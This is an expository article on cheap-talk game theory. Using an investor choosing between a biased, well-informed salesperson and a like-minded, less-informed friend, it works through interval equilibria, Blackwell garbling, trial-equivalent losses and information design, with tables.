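# Why a receiver may prefer a like-minded but less-informed source to a better-informed one with different preferences

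## The choice and how to measure what a source is worth

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies advice between people whose interests differ. In the basic setting, a source with some information sends a report to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The source chooses the report with that effect in mind. One counterintuitive finding is that a receiver who makes no errors of reasoning can do better with a less-informed source who wants the same outcome than with an expert who wants a different one.

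*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an investor who must decide how much to put into a mutual fund. The right amount depends on how the economy will do, which she isn't trained to judge, so she relies on other people. Suppose she has time to ask only one of two people. A salesperson at the fund company has read all the briefings but would like her to invest somewhat more than is good for her. A friend has read only a couple of newspaper articles but just wants her to do well.

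### What the receiver loses

The *state*, x, is the unknown fact that the best decision depends on. It is a number between 0 and 1, scaled to equal the share of her savings the investor would put into the fund if she knew how the economy would turn out. Nobody sees x directly, but people do see *signals*, which are noisy observations of x, such as last quarter's job figures for one industry. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, so halving the variance doubles the precision.

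The salesperson's ideal investment is x + b, where b is the *preference gap*, the distance between the decision he wants and the one she wants when both know the same facts. With a gap of 0.2, he wants her to invest 0.7 when the right share for her is 0.5, and 0.3 when it is 0.1. The investment he wants therefore still depends on the economy, and he would rather she kept most of her money out of a collapsing market. If he instead wanted her to invest everything whatever the economy did, she could learn nothing from his unsupported claims.

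If the investor chooses y, her loss is (y − x)². Missing by 0.2 costs four times as much as missing by 0.1. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, who use the same formula, give the usual two reasons for it: decisions get progressively worse the further they lie from the right one, and the algebra stays manageable. It also has a property on which nearly everything else rests. After a report m, the expected loss from choosing y splits into two parts:

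E[(y − x)² | m] = Var(x | m) + (y − E[x | m])²

The investor controls only the last term, and she makes it zero by choosing her best estimate of x given the report. This leaves the variance of x, which is her remaining uncertainty after hearing the report. The average of this variance over all the reports she might hear is the *receiver's loss*. A source is worth more to her when this loss is smaller.

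*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) derives the same expression for the expected loss of a political leader who consults advisors. The advisor's expected loss is the leader's plus b², which is a constant. So before any evidence comes in, the salesperson wants the investor to be as well informed as possible, because a vague report raises his expected loss by as much as hers. But once he has seen the figures, he can gain by distorting them.

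### The benchmark: sources with nothing to gain

If b is zero for everyone and every source passes on what it has seen, the better-informed source is never the worse choice. This follows from a result that holds much more generally than for squared loss.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used a demanding definition of "more informative". One experiment (any procedure that produces a signal) is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any risk a person can achieve with the second is also achievable with the first. A signal Q is a *garbling* of a signal P if someone who has P can produce Q from it by adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing anything more about the state. If Q is a garbling of P, then P is more informative than Q, so there is no need to check every decision problem. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the garbling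 condition as Q = PM, where P and Q are tables giving the probability of each outcome in each state, and M is a table of probabilities that does not depend on the state.

If Q is a garbling of P, the owner of P can run the lottery M herself, obtain something statistically identical to Q, and then decide as the owner of Q would have. She can do this in any decision problem, so she can never do worse than the owner of Q. Blackwell proved this direction in 1951, but proved the converse only for two possible states. Two years later, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that the two comparisons coincide, without an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

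If the salesperson has read everything the friend has read and more, then the friend's information is a garbling of his, because he could reproduce it by forgetting the extra material. The two need not have read the same articles. Someone with four independent observations can discard two and be exactly as well informed as someone with two observations of the same kind. The investor may also have evidence of her own. Blackwell showed in the same 1951 paper that adding this evidence to both sides doesn't change the ranking, as long as it is independent of theirs.

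The order leaves many pairs of signals unranked because, in the definition used in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), one signal ranks above another only if every decision maker prefers it. One analyst may be good at spotting booms and another at spotting slumps, and which is more useful depends on what the client stands to lose. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the order "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one. A simpler alternative, listed in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is to fix one decision problem and compute the value of each signal in it. The problem used here has squared loss, and the resulting values apply only to that problem.

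If both sources are honest, the investor should ask the salesperson. The investor has reason to prefer the friend only if information is lost between source and receiver. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which ranks the signals a decision maker observes, because the investor observes only the salesperson's report. However the salesperson reports, the report is a garbling of what he knows. If it loses enough information, it can be less useful to the investor than an honest report from the less-informed friend.

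### A yardstick counted in trials

Defining "enough" requires a common unit, which the model in *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) provides. Migrow and colleagues build on the same model. Initially, every value of the state x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A signal is a yes-or-no trial that comes out "yes" with probability x. For the investor, a trial could be whether some industry grew last quarter, with a yes more likely the healthier the economy is.

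A like-minded source sees n such trials and reports them truthfully. If l of them came out yes, the receiver's best estimate of the state is (l + 1)/(n + 2). One trial with a yes moves her from 1/2 to 2/3, and one with a no moves her to 1/3. The variance that remains is

(l + 1)(n − l + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

and since each count from 0 to n is equally likely in advance, averaging over the counts gives a short formula for the receiver's loss: **1/(6(n + 2))**. If the receiver has seen a trial of her own, it simply counts towards n.

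| Trials (n) | Receiver's loss | Typical miss (square root of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1/18 = 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1/30 = 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1/36 = 0.028 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1/72 = 0.014 | 0.12 |

The benefit of each additional trial falls quickly. The first trial removes a third of the loss, and the next three together remove the same amount. Even a source who knew the state exactly and reported it truthfully would improve on a four-trial friend by only 0.028. The choice between a friend and an expert is hard partly because the expert can have seen far more trials and still reduce the loss only modestly further, so moderate distortion in transmission can cancel the expert's advantage.

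The formula can also be used to convert a loss into a number of trials. A report from any source that leaves a loss of L is worth 1/(6L) − 2 honest trials. Suppose the salesperson has looked at four industries. He tells clients that there are encouraging signs if at least one of the four grew, and that there are none otherwise. His reports are true, and the investor is not deceived, because she knows about this habit and allows for it. When she hears of encouraging signs, which happens four times in five, she estimates the state at 7/12. When she hears that there are none, she estimates it at 1/6. Her average loss is 1/18, or 0.056, the same as if a friend had looked at a single industry and told her the result. A friend who had looked at two would therefore serve her better than the salesperson who had looked at four.

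Nothing so far explains why he would adopt that habit and not a more informative one. That depends on the preference gap.

### Three meanings of "like-minded"

In ordinary speech, a like-minded person is someone who thinks as you do. In the models, that can mean at least three different things, and a source can be like-minded in one sense but not in the others.

In the plain sense of the term, a like-minded source has the same preferences as the receiver, or nearly the same, so the two would make the same or nearly the same decision if both knew the facts. Most of the literature on advice starts from this definition. The founding result, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), concerns messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff and that nobody can check. A source whose preferences differ from the receiver's will, in effect, report only which of several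 intervals the state lies in. Under some further assumptions, and if the two sides use the most informative way of communicating available to them, the receiver's expected payoff rises as their preferences become more similar.

*The same prior beliefs.* Two people can want the same thing and still start from different views of what is likely. Che and Kartik use "like-minded" only for an adviser who shares the decision maker's starting view. They give the example of a firm choosing between two technologies, where everyone on the staff wants the better one but they disagree about which one that probably is. Evidence doesn't remove such a disagreement unless it is conclusive. If the adviser's starting estimate is 2 units above the decision maker's, and a signal arrives that deserves as much weight as a starting estimate, both move halfway towards the signal and end up 1 unit apart. When the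 adviser chooses what to disclose, that remaining unit works much like a preference gap and gives him a reason to hold back evidence that would move the decision in what he thinks is the wrong direction. If his effort in finding evidence is fixed, the decision maker strictly prefers an adviser who shares her prior, except where the evidence would be conclusive.

Even when sources report their beliefs honestly, a receiver who hears a conclusion without the evidence behind it has to work out how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the source's prior outlook. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) calls a source's belief before it sees its signal its perspective, and lets the receiver be unsure what that perspective is. In the model, the better the receiver understands a source's perspective, the more she can learn from its report, however far that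 perspective is from her own. One of the paper's examples is election polling, where a firm with a well-known house effect (a habitual lean in its results) may tell a reader more than a firm with larger samples and unknown biases. "Like-minded" is therefore a slightly misleading label for a well-understood source, though in practice people usually understand best the ways of judging that they share.

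The investor's friend is like-minded in that they have the same preferences, but the friend may well be a lifelong pessimist about the stock market. If the investor knows how pessimistic the friend is, she can allow for it.

### Why some slants can be subtracted

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos high is as good as a perfect one for anyone who knows about the error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, states the general rule that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error. In Blackwell's terms, the shifted reading and the true reading are garblings of each other, and so equally informative, because one can turn either into the other by adding or subtracting two kilos without knowing the weight. Other faults can lose information. A scale that sticks at 100 kilos gives the same reading for different weights, and no arithmetic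 can recover the difference. A scale that reads high by an unknown amount leaves its owner with that amount as extra uncertainty.

The receiver might treat the salesperson in the same way, marking his figures down because he always talks the economy up. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this is her best response to a source whose average slant is the same in every state. After she subtracts the slant, her loss is the variance of what she hears.

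But a salesperson, unlike a scale, responds to the correction. Suppose his gap is 0.1 and nobody can check the numbers he reports. If the investor takes them at face value, he does best to report 0.1 above his own estimate. Once she catches on and subtracts 0.1, he does best to report 0.2 above it. If she then subtracts 0.2, he moves to 0.3, and so on. His preferred slant always exceeds her correction by the gap, so there is no figure at which both would stop, leaving aside the highest and lowest possible reports. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, given the other's. A pair in which he adds a constant and she subtracts one therefore cannot be an equilibrium unless the gap is zero.

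Haghtalab and colleagues call the source's incentive to sway the investor's decision "persuasion temptation". When the source can say anything without penalty, this temptation leads it to name intervals instead of exact numbers. When the source can only select among true and checkable facts, it chooses more extreme ones, which are usually less reliable guides to the state. In both cases, the investor's decision is not too high on average, because she knows the source's preferences and corrects for them. But her estimate is less precise than the salesperson's knowledge would have allowed, and by the formula for her loss, this lost precision is the only harm she suffers from the gap between their preferences.

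## How a difference in preferences blurs unverifiable advice

Suppose the salesperson knows the state exactly and has a preference gap of 0.1. He can say anything without penalty, his words bind neither him nor the investor, and she can't check them. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much she can still learn from them. In the simplest version of their model, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely and losses are squared. The answer is then a short formula, which we can use to calculate how many trials a friend needs to be the better person to ask.

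### Why she can't take him at his word

If he adds a constant to his figures and she subtracts it, he wants to add 0.1 more than she subtracts. A more elaborate code fails for the same reason. If any code let her work out x from his report, she would invest exactly x. But when x is 0.5, he wants her to invest 0.6, so he would send the report he would otherwise send when x is 0.6, and she could no longer work out x from what he sends.

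This argument requires only a nonzero gap and a source who can exaggerate slightly, which someone with coarser knowledge may be unable to do. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a study of repeated advice, restates the result that in a single exchange the source conveys all its information if and only if b = 0.

### Why his reports collapse into intervals

Small exaggerations ruin a precise code. If the investor responds to only a few different reports, and her responses are far apart, the salesperson can't raise her investment by just 0.1. He can only move her to the next investment up, which may be further above his ideal than the honest one is below it. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, describe the intervals as giving the sender a reason not to exaggerate in this way.

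Every equilibrium of the model has this form. Wolitzky (2024) gives a general proof in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and the proof is short with squared losses. For any two investments that she makes in equilibrium, a lower one y and a higher one y′, the salesperson prefers the report that leads to the one nearer his ideal, x + b. He is indifferent at the state t where his ideal, t + b, is halfway between y and y′. Below t he prefers the report that leads to y, and above t the one that leads to y′. So the states that lead to y can't interleave with those that lead to y′, and each investment corresponds to one unbroken interval of states.

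Any two investments must also differ by at least twice the gap. She chooses y only when x is at or below t, and y is her best estimate of x, so y is at most t. Since t + b is halfway between y and y′, y′ is at least t + 2b. Only a limited number of investments can therefore fit between 0 and 1.

The theorem that such equilibria exist is correct, but its original 1982 proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to those statements and a corrected proof.

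The salesperson can give a precise figure even when it conveys only an interval. In the equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel describe, he picks a figure at random from the interval that contains the state. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out that his words and the way he picks them don't matter, as long as he uses different words for different intervals. He may tell one client 0.48 and another 0.91, and a client who understands his position will invest the same amount after hearing either. Some professions use openly coarse scales. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, mention equity analysts who rate shares on a five-point scale from Strong Sell to Strong Buy, although a standardised scale can have other causes.

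### Two intervals worked out

Let the salesperson use two reports, "weak" when the state is below t and "strong" when it is above. After "weak" the investor knows only that x lies between 0 and t, so she invests t/2, the middle of that interval. After "strong" she invests (1 + t)/2. At the boundary his ideal has to be halfway between these two amounts:

t + b = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

Solving for t gives **t = 1/2 − 2b**. With a gap of b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and she invests 0.15 after "weak" and 0.65 after "strong". At x = 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both investments. At x = 0.29 he wants 0.39, so he does slightly better by honestly saying "weak".

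A boundary in the middle would give her more information, but he wouldn't keep to it. She would invest 0.25 after "weak" and 0.75 after "strong", and in any state between 0.4 and 0.5 he would want an amount nearer to 0.75, so he would say "strong". Once she realised that "strong" covered these states too, she would invest less after hearing it. She would also invest less after "weak", which would now cover only states below 0.4. He would then prefer to say "strong" in some of those states as well, and the boundary would keep falling until it reached 0.3.

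As a result, this salesperson's bad news is more precise than his good news. "Weak" places the state within a range of 0.3, and "strong" only within a range of 0.7. Because he wants her to invest more, she learns more from him when he advises against investing.

If all states are equally likely, the state falls in an interval of length l with probability l, and the variance within that interval is l²/12. Her loss is therefore the sum of l³/12 over the intervals, here (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308. Without any advice it would be 0.0833, so the salesperson still helps her considerably.

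The vagueness hurts him too. His expected loss is hers plus b², or about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could commit to telling her the exact state. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, makes the same observation about experts whose preferences differ slightly from the decision maker's. Such an expert may prefer telling the whole truth to being vague, but he can't do so credibly, because if the decision maker trusted him he would have a reason to lie.

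### Smaller gaps and more intervals

A smaller gap b between the two parties' preferences allows finer reports. If two neighbouring intervals meet at t, the lower of length l and the upper of length m, the investor chooses t − l/2 after a report of the lower interval and t + m/2 after a report of the upper one. The midpoint of these choices, t + (m − l)/4, must equal t + b. So m = l + 4b, which means each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the gap.

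If there are N intervals and the lowest has length l, their lengths add up to Nl + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

At most N different reports can carry information, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. Two intervals require a gap below 1/4, three a gap below 1/12, and four a gap below 1/24. A gap of 0.05, for example, allows three intervals, with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47.

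Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, use this version of the model to study what firms should tell employees about their potential. They give the receiver's loss as

L = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is what she would lose if the N intervals were all equally long. The rest arises because the intervals are unequal, and it grows with the square of the gap. With b = 0.1 and N = 2, the formula gives 0.0208 + 0.01, which is the 0.0308 found above. Kishishita and Tsujita also show that the loss doesn't jump when a growing gap removes an interval, because the lowest interval has by then shrunk to nothing.

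### How many trials the friend needs

The friend's loss after n honest trials is 1/(6(n + 2)), which Argenziano and colleagues also derive. The table, calculated for this report from these two published formulas, compares a salesperson who knows the state exactly with a friend whose gap is zero and who has seen only a few yes-or-no trials.

| Gap (b) | Intervals (N) | Investor's loss with the salesperson | His advice in honest trials | Trials a friend needs to do better |
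|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.043 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 23.5 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 48.5 | 49 |

When the gap between their preferences is 0.25, the salesperson conveys nothing to the investor, although he knows everything and the amount he wants her to invest still depends on the economy. At a gap of 0.2, he is worth listening to if she has no other source, but a friend who has checked whether one industry grew last quarter is better: her expected loss is 0.056 with the friend and 0.061 with the salesperson. At a gap of 0.1, a friend who has checked three industries is slightly worse than the salesperson (0.033 against 0.031), but one who has checked four is better (0.028).

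The values in the last column are roughly 1/(2b) − 2. For a gap b of up to 0.25, the investor's loss with the salesperson is at most b/3 and usually only a little less. A loss of b/3 converts to 1/(2b) − 2 trials, and the exact value of the salesperson's advice is less than one trial higher. Halving the gap therefore roughly doubles the number of trials the friend needs and adds two. At a gap of 0.01, the friend would need to have seen 49 industries. Few friends will have seen that many, so the investor should ask the salesperson.

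Whether a gap is small depends on how uncertain the investor is. The figures assume that the right share could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose she already knows that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. A gap of 0.05 is then a quarter of the range, and a salesperson with that gap can tell her nothing more. The same salesperson would be more useful than eight trials to someone who had no idea whether to invest at all. So an expert with somewhat different preferences is most useful on broad questions and may be no use for fine adjustments, even though those seem to call for an expert.

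### What the figures take for granted

The table shows the salesperson at his most informative, but he may convey less. In the equilibrium that game theorists call *babbling*, he talks at random and the investor ignores him, and neither gains by being the only one to change. Babbling is an equilibrium at every gap, even between the investor and the friend. There can also be equilibria between these extremes. At a gap of 0.05, for example, the salesperson and the investor could settle on two intervals instead of three. Her loss would then be 0.023, and six trials would be enough for her to prefer the friend.

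The usual reason for choosing the equilibrium with the most intervals is that both sides prefer it before the state is known. Wolitzky reports another reason, from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in 2008. Take the two-interval equilibrium at a gap of 0.05 and suppose that x is 0, the worst possible state. The salesperson wants her to invest 0.05, but a report of "weak" leads her to invest 0.2. He would rather convince her that x is 0, since she would then invest nothing and he would miss his ideal by only 0.05. It seems natural for her to believe him, because he always wants her to invest more. With three intervals, the lowest report leads her to invest 0.067, which is closer to his ideal than 0, so he has no reason to reveal that x is 0. In this version of the model, only the equilibrium with the most intervals removes that reason. This makes it a sensible prediction, but two people who have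 never dealt with each other may still fail to arrive at it.

The salesperson can do slightly better than the table shows if some of his messages are randomly replaced. In an example from Blume and colleagues with a gap of 0.1, this happens to one message in 126. After a low report, the investor allows for a possible error and invests a little more. This suits the salesperson, so he has less reason to exaggerate in low states. Three intervals become possible, and the investor's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 even though some messages are replaced. An impartial go-between could achieve the same by garbling the reports on purpose.

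Blume and colleagues cite a proof by Goltsman and others that no go-between can bring her loss below b(1 − b)/3. Using this bound changes the last column of the table only in the row where the gap is 0.2. The loss there could fall to 0.053, so a friend would need two trials instead of one.

The investor in the table also has no evidence of her own. Such evidence would add to what the friend tells her, but it could make the salesperson's advice worse. Moreno de Barreda gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and an expert whose gap is 1/3. An uninformed decision maker can learn from him whether the state is 0, and her loss is 0.042. Suppose she also has a signal of her own that is right 70 per cent of the time. The expert knows that this signal will tend to pull her decision back towards the truth, so exaggerating becomes safer for him, and he can no longer credibly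 report even the lowest state. She then has only her own signal to rely on, and her loss rises to 0.071.

The effect depends on the kind of evidence. Ishida and Shimizu study a receiver whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and she doesn't know which. If the sender's report contradicts the signal, she concludes that the signal was noise and relies entirely on the report. An exaggeration then moves her further than the sender would like, which helps deter him from exaggerating. In their model, the sender can convey some information even at a preference gap of 0.25.

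Finally, both sides must know the gap. With a gap of 0.1, an investor who suspected nothing and believed every figure would invest 0.1 too much and lose only 0.01, the same as if she had let the adviser decide. An investor who knows about the gap loses three times as much. At gaps of 0.1 or less, most of the loss in the table therefore comes from the investor's justified distrust, which the adviser can't remove by promising to be honest. At a gap of 0.2, more than half of the loss would remain even if she believed every figure.

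The figures no longer apply if the receiver knows that her preferences may differ from the source's but not by how much. Moreno de Barreda cites several papers in which this uncertainty allows the source to convey more information, because the receiver reacts less strongly to each message. In one of them, by Morgan and Stocken, a source who shares the receiver's preferences can reveal sufficiently low states exactly. High states remain blurred, because the receiver can't tell whether a favourable report came from a like-minded source or from one who wanted her to invest more.

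## Why the same biased source can be worth more when it knows less

So far the salesperson has known the state exactly and only his preference gap has varied, but here the gap stays at 0.2 and his knowledge varies. If he knows the state exactly, the investor's loss is 0.061, and a friend who has seen a single trial would serve her better. If he knew only whether x was above or below one half, he would honestly tell her which, and her loss would be 0.021. A friend would then need to have seen seven trials to serve her better.

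### The overshooting test

Suppose the source receives one of two signals and the investor believes what he reports. She chooses y after the low report and y′ after the high one. These are also his best estimates of x, because he knows only the signal.

After the low signal he wants y + b. If he is honest, her decision falls short of this by b. If he lies, it overshoots by y′ − y − b. He therefore prefers honesty as long as the overshoot is at least as large as the shortfall, which means

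**2b ≤ y′ − y**

After the high signal he has no reason to lie, since he wants her to invest more than y′ and the lie would make her invest less. His remaining uncertainty about x doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same amount to his expected loss whichever report he sends.

The source who knows only which half x lies in passes this test, because the receiver's decisions, 0.25 and 0.75, are 0.5 apart and twice his gap is only 0.4. Each report leaves her with an interval of length 1/2, so her loss is (1/2)²/12 = 1/48, or about 0.021. He would pass at any gap up to 0.25, where a source who knows x exactly conveys nothing.

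Exact knowledge undermines the arrangement because it shows the source when lying would benefit him. If the investor kept trusting him and x was below one half, saying "upper half" would reduce his squared miss by x − 0.3. He would gain 0.15 at x = 0.45 and lose 0.3 at x = 0. If he knew x, he would therefore lie whenever it was between 0.3 and 0.5. If he knows only that x is in the lower half, he can't tell when lying would help, so he has to go by the average. Since x averages 0.25 there, lying would increase his squared miss by 0.05 on average.

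Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that the quality of what a source communicates peaks when his own information is imperfect. They suggest applying the model to equity analysts who advise investors on what a firm is worth. An analyst who gets better access to the firm could then give less useful advice, even though his incentives haven't changed.

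### Choosing what the source may learn

If a biased source is more useful when it lacks certain information, the receiver may want to restrict what it learns. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, studied a principal who can limit the precision of an expert's information without seeing the information itself. Dessein had earlier shown that a principal does better to let a perfectly informed expert make the decision than to ask for advice, provided their preferences are not too far apart. Ivanov found that asking for advice becomes the better choice when the principal can restrict what the expert knows.

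In the uniform example, suppose the source learns only which of N equal intervals contains x. Neighbouring decisions are then 1/N apart, and he is honest as long as 2b ≤ 1/N. The investor's loss is 1/(12N²), the same as she would have with 2N² − 2 honest trials. If she instead lets a fully informed source decide for her, her loss is b².

| Gap (b) | Loss: source knows x and advises | Loss: source knows x and decides | Equal intervals he can report honestly | Loss: source knows only the interval | His advice in honest trials |
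|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 2 | 0.021 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.021 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 3 | 0.0093 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.0033 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.0008 | 198 |

At a gap of 0.1, a friend with four trials beats a salesperson who knows x exactly, but the friend needs 49 trials to beat a salesperson who knows only which fifth of the range x lies in. The case for the friend therefore depends heavily on how precisely the salesperson knows x, as well as on the gap.

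Equal intervals are not always the best design. At a gap of 0.2, the source could instead learn whether x is in the bottom fifth, the middle three-fifths or the top fifth. The decisions would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are far enough apart for the source to report honestly, and the loss would be 0.019 instead of 0.021. *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Cheap-Talk Games* (2023) shows that even dividing the range into unbroken intervals isn't always optimal.

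The source may welcome such limits too. His expected loss is the receiver's plus b², so at a gap of 0.2 it falls from 0.101 to 0.061 if he sees only which half x lies in. Arieli (2024) similarly proves in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* that whenever a fully informed sender can gain from having his information garbled, the receiver can gain too.

Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, let the sender choose the limits on what he learns. Their examples include a think tank that publicly commits to a study, sees the result in private and then announces whatever it likes. More information lets the sender make better use of what he learns, but it can also give him more reason to misreport. One application has two states, in one of which both sides want the same action. Under mild conditions, the best study for the sender can produce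 conclusive evidence of that state, but it may not detect the state every time it occurs, even though the sender would have no reason to hide it.

These results hold only if the investor knows how much the salesperson knows. Suppose he is supposed to learn only which half x lies in, but can secretly find out x for free. As long as she trusted him, he could cut his expected loss by 0.02, and hers would double to 0.041. Once she expected him to look, they would return to the equilibrium for a fully informed source, where her expected loss is 0.061.

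A cost of learning can help here, because a source won't gather costly detail that he would then keep to himself. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, shows that a sender who gathers costly information passes on all of it in every equilibrium. The cost can also change which recommendations are vague. A salesperson who knows x exactly is most precise when he advises against investing. But in Pei's uniform version, where the sender can choose any finite division of the range, a sender who wants a higher decision can be more precise when he recommends a higher one.

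A receiver who controls when the source learns things can do better still. In Ivanov's *Dynamic learning and strategic communication*, the receiver chooses an experiment in each period, only the source sees the result, and the receiver asks for a report before choosing the next experiment. She can learn the exact state this way, even from a source whose preferences conflict with hers. Few customers have that much control over what a salesperson learns.

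### When better knowledge makes the source more honest

The overshooting test also implies the opposite effect. If a source has only a yes-or-no signal, greater accuracy makes each report move the investor further, so a lie is more likely to overshoot.

Suppose the salesperson's signal about which half x lies in is right 80 per cent of the time. An investor who believed him would choose 0.35 or 0.65. These are only 0.3 apart, so with a gap of 0.2 he would always say "upper half", and she would learn nothing. At 90 per cent accuracy the decisions are 0.3 and 0.7, which are just far enough apart for him to be honest, and her loss is 0.043. At 100 per cent it is 0.021. Up to this point a more competent source is better for her, and she has good reason to ignore a mediocre one. Her loss rises again only when he begins to see differences within each half, eventually reaching 0.061.

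Both effects operate at once with the yes-or-no trials used to measure the friend's knowledge. After n trials the source's possible estimates are 1/(n + 2) apart, so he reports the exact count honestly only if his gap is at most 1/(2(n + 2)). This *truth-telling threshold* is 1/6 for one trial, 1/12 for four and 1/24 for ten. If his gap is larger, he may still be able to report something coarser. The table shows the most he can convey when his gap is 0.2 and each trial is an observation of whether some industry grew.

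| What the source has seen | What he can credibly report | Investor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 industries | Nothing | 0.083 |
| 3 industries | Whether at least one grew | 0.053 |
| 4 industries | Whether at least one grew | 0.056 |
| 10 industries | Whether at least one grew | 0.066 |
| The exact state | Whether x is above 0.1 | 0.061 |

With three industries, the investor chooses 0.2 if none grew and 0.6 otherwise. These choices are 0.4 apart, exactly twice the gap of 0.2. A source who saw one of the three grow estimates x at 0.4 but wants the investor to choose 0.6, so he groups his result with the better ones. The salesperson who looked at four industries told clients only whether any had grown for the same reason: with a gap of 0.2, he couldn't credibly tell them more.

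Looking at more industries helps at first, because no growth in three industries is worse news than no growth in one. Beyond three, the share of cases in which the source reports that none grew falls, from one in four with three industries to one in eleven with ten. The other report then covers nearly every case, and the source can't credibly divide it because the results within it are too close together. So better knowledge helps when it spreads the source's possible estimates further apart, and can hurt when it adds new ones in between.

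The first effect underlies a well-known argument about central banks. In *Competence Implies Credibility*, Moscarini (2007) studies a bank that announces its policy intentions in cheap talk. The bank's credibility is higher when it can credibly make finer distinctions, and it rises with the ratio of the bank's competence to its inflation bias. Frankel and Kartik (2018) explain the mechanism in *What kind of central bank competence?*. The bank wants the public to expect low inflation, because inflation above what people expect raises output. But if expectations fall too far, the bank must either accept inflation below its own target or push output higher than it wants. A bank with an accurate estimate of the right inflation rate relies on it more when setting policy, so the public reacts more strongly to its announcements and a given understatement hurts the bank more.

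Frankel and Kartik's own model, in which the public watches what the bank does instead of listening to what it says, gives a more mixed result. It helps if the bank knows more about its goals, such as the right inflation rate, but knowing more about temporary disturbances to how policy works does not always help. When the bank knows a lot about these disturbances, people attribute a loosening of policy to them and hardly change their expectations, which makes surprise inflation more tempting. For a bank with a strong enough inflation bias, knowing nothing about the disturbances can be better than knowing everything.

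A strong reaction from the receiver can also make a source say less, if the source's bias takes a different form. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) model an adviser who can withhold her evidence but can't falsify it, and who earns a reward for revealing it. Her ideal policy is closer to the status quo than the leader's, and the disagreement grows as the evidence points further from the status quo. In the extreme case, she wants no change at all and reveals her evidence only if the square of the resulting policy change is smaller than the reward. Since the leader changes policy more in response to a more competent adviser, that adviser hides more. If the reward is positive but small, and the adviser's ideal is closer to the status quo than to the leader's ideal, the leader does best with an adviser of limited competence. Denisenko and colleagues note that the effect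 reverses if the gap is constant, like the salesperson's, and more competent advisers then reveal more.

### When the receiver has evidence of her own

The investor's own evidence can make the salesperson's advice worse, as the earlier three-state example showed. Her evidence makes her react less to each report, which, by the overshooting test, makes lying safer for the salesperson.

The earlier salesperson knows only which half x lies in and has a gap of 0.2. If the investor has looked at one industry herself, the distance between her decisions after his two possible reports shrinks from 0.5 to 0.44, whatever she found. He still reports honestly, and he does so after she looks at a second industry too, which leaves her with a loss of 0.017. If she looks at a third, her decisions respond too weakly to his report to deter him from misreporting, so his report becomes uninformative. She then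 has to rely on her own three observations, and her loss doubles to 0.033. She would have done better to look at no industries and ask him. Without his help, she would need to look at seven industries to do better than that.

Moreno de Barreda separates two effects of the investor's private signal when the source knows x exactly. The signal moves her decision towards the truth, which favours vague reports because she relies on it most when the report tells her little. It also makes her decision harder for the source to predict, which gives him some reason to be precise if he dislikes risk. With squared losses, the first effect is stronger. For any gap between their preferences, he conveys nothing if her private signal is accurate enough.

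The investor's signal can leave her better or worse off, depending on how informative it is. Moreno de Barreda considers a gap of 0.05, at which the source can report three intervals, and gives the receiver a signal with normally distributed noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries of the intervals shift from 0.13 and 0.47 to 0.09 and 0.39. This less even division lowers her payoff by 0.0054 and the signal's information raises it by 0.0051, so she is very slightly worse off than with no signal. She is better off only if the standard deviation is below about 0.17. With uniformly distributed noise, the harmful range is much narrower. If the source would convey nothing without her signal, having the signal can only help her.

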